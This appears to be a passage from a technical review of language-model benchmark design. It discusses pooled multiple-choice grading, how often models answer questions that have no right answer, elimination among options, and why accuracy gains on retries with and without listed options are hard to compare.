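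On MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images, the nine vision models lost 6 to 18 points. Rankings stayed similar on the text benchmarks but changed more on the image and video ones.

Scoring whole groups makes the test much harder to pass by luck. Random guessing would get all five questions in a QuALITY group right about once in 1,000 tries under ordinary multiple choice, but only once in 1.9 million with pooling. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 79% of the groups entirely right with ordinary multiple choice and 68% with pooling. If an evaluator said only that a group contained an error, a model guessing blindly would learn almost nothing.

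Eltahir and colleagues conclude that weaker models gained most from elimination, but their GPQA results don't fit this well. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on GPQA, at 31.1%, and lost only 1.2 points, while gpt-oss-120b lost almost 15. A model already close to the 25% expected from guessing has little accuracy to lose.

#### When the right answer is missing

In another test, Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and told the models to write "none" when no answer fit. They also gave each question its own list with a printed "none" option. The table shows how often models answered a question that had no right answer, and how often they chose "none" when the right answer was there.

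| Model | Answered anyway, pooled | Answered anyway, printed "none" | Wrongly chose "none", pooled | Wrongly chose "none", printed "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 11% |

Seven of the eight open-weight models answered 87% to 100% of the unanswerable questions in the pooled format. Either choosing the least bad option or habitually answering every question would produce these high rates. The effect of the printed option suggests that they come largely from that habit or from overlooking the instruction. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 38% of the unanswerable questions on GPQA.

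#### Eliminating answers across questions

Each option in a pooled list can be used only once, so a model that correctly identifies four answers in a QuALITY group has 16 options left for the fifth question instead of 20. This raises its chance of guessing correctly from 5% to 6.25%. The effect seems to matter little in practice. When Eltahir and colleagues allowed five of the models to use an option twice, no score changed by more than 1.4 points.

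A model can eliminate far more by working out which options belong to which question. On QuALITY, 82% to 97% of each model's choices came from the four options originally written for the question, compared with 20% expected by chance. A model that recognises those four can eliminate among them as it would in an ordinary multiple-choice question. Gemma 3 12B's pooled accuracy of 29.9% on GPQA is about what it would get by recognising the four options and then doing little better than guessing.

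This makes the drop in accuracy an uncertain measure of elimination. When Gemini 3.6 Flash chose from a question's own options, it was right 90.2% of the time, close to its 91.6% under ordinary multiple choice. Its loss came from choosing options from other questions. Qwen2.5-7B must have done worse even among a question's own four options, since it chose from them at least 82% of the time but got only 46.7% of its answers right. Answering five questions at once may have caused some of these mistakes. The researchers' control with unrelated options might not have revealed this, because its options were easier to tell apart.

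The same uncertainty affects retries. Suppose the evaluator confirms four answers and rejects the fifth, which the model had chosen from the question's own options. A model guessing blindly has 15 options left and a 6.7% chance of success, while one that recognises the question's own options has three left and a 33% chance.

Pooling also requires several questions on the same passage or topic, and an option written for one question can answer another. Screening models flagged this problem in 7.5% of the QuALITY questions.

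### Why a smaller gain doesn't prove elimination

A model may gain less from retries after the options are removed because it can no longer eliminate wrong ones, or because the questions have become harder. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), the average accuracy of 11 models on the same GPQA-Diamond questions fell from 66% with options to 51% without them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a fall from 86.9% to about 71% on questions about the news. The gap was 22 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. Retries without options therefore start from a larger and different set of errors, and the additional errors may be harder or easier to correct.

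A list of answer options can also help a model notice or hide a mistake. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that calculated a badly wrong value, saw that it wasn't among the options, and chose the nearest one. A model can get the right answer this way without eliminating any options. In free response, the same calculation would produce a wrong answer, and the model would have no options to check its result against.

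Some questions become easier without options. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended formats on questions about long recordings. In 19% of cases, models succeeded only with options, but in 6% they succeeded only without them. In one example, five models named the right answer in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options.

Partial credit complicates the comparison further. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% with options and 45.0% without them on 200 questions about space and position in video, but another 20% of its answers without options were partly right. A retry that completed a partly right answer would count as a full correction, even though much of the answer was already right.

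Epstein's results show the same difficulty in reverse. Models had given wrong answers to nine free-text questions in 107 cases, even when given the relevant rule. After Epstein added lists of options, this fell to 16. Grading that ignored differences such as capital letters and dashes would have accepted 25 of the 107 answers. For the rest, the data can't show how much of the improvement came from removing penalties for wording and how much from making the task easier.

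A better experiment would use only questions that the model missed in both formats. Within each format, it would compare how the model does when it starts afresh with how it does after being told that its first answer was wrong.

| Format | Errors corrected by a fresh attempt | Errors corrected after "wrong" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 14% | 36% | 22 points |
| Free response | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

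The fresh attempts show how easily models correct their errors in each format without feedback. The feedback message helps by 17 points more when the options are listed, as expected if models exclude the answer they already tried. Some of those 17 points could still come from reasoning, because a model told that its answer was wrong can test each remaining option against the question.
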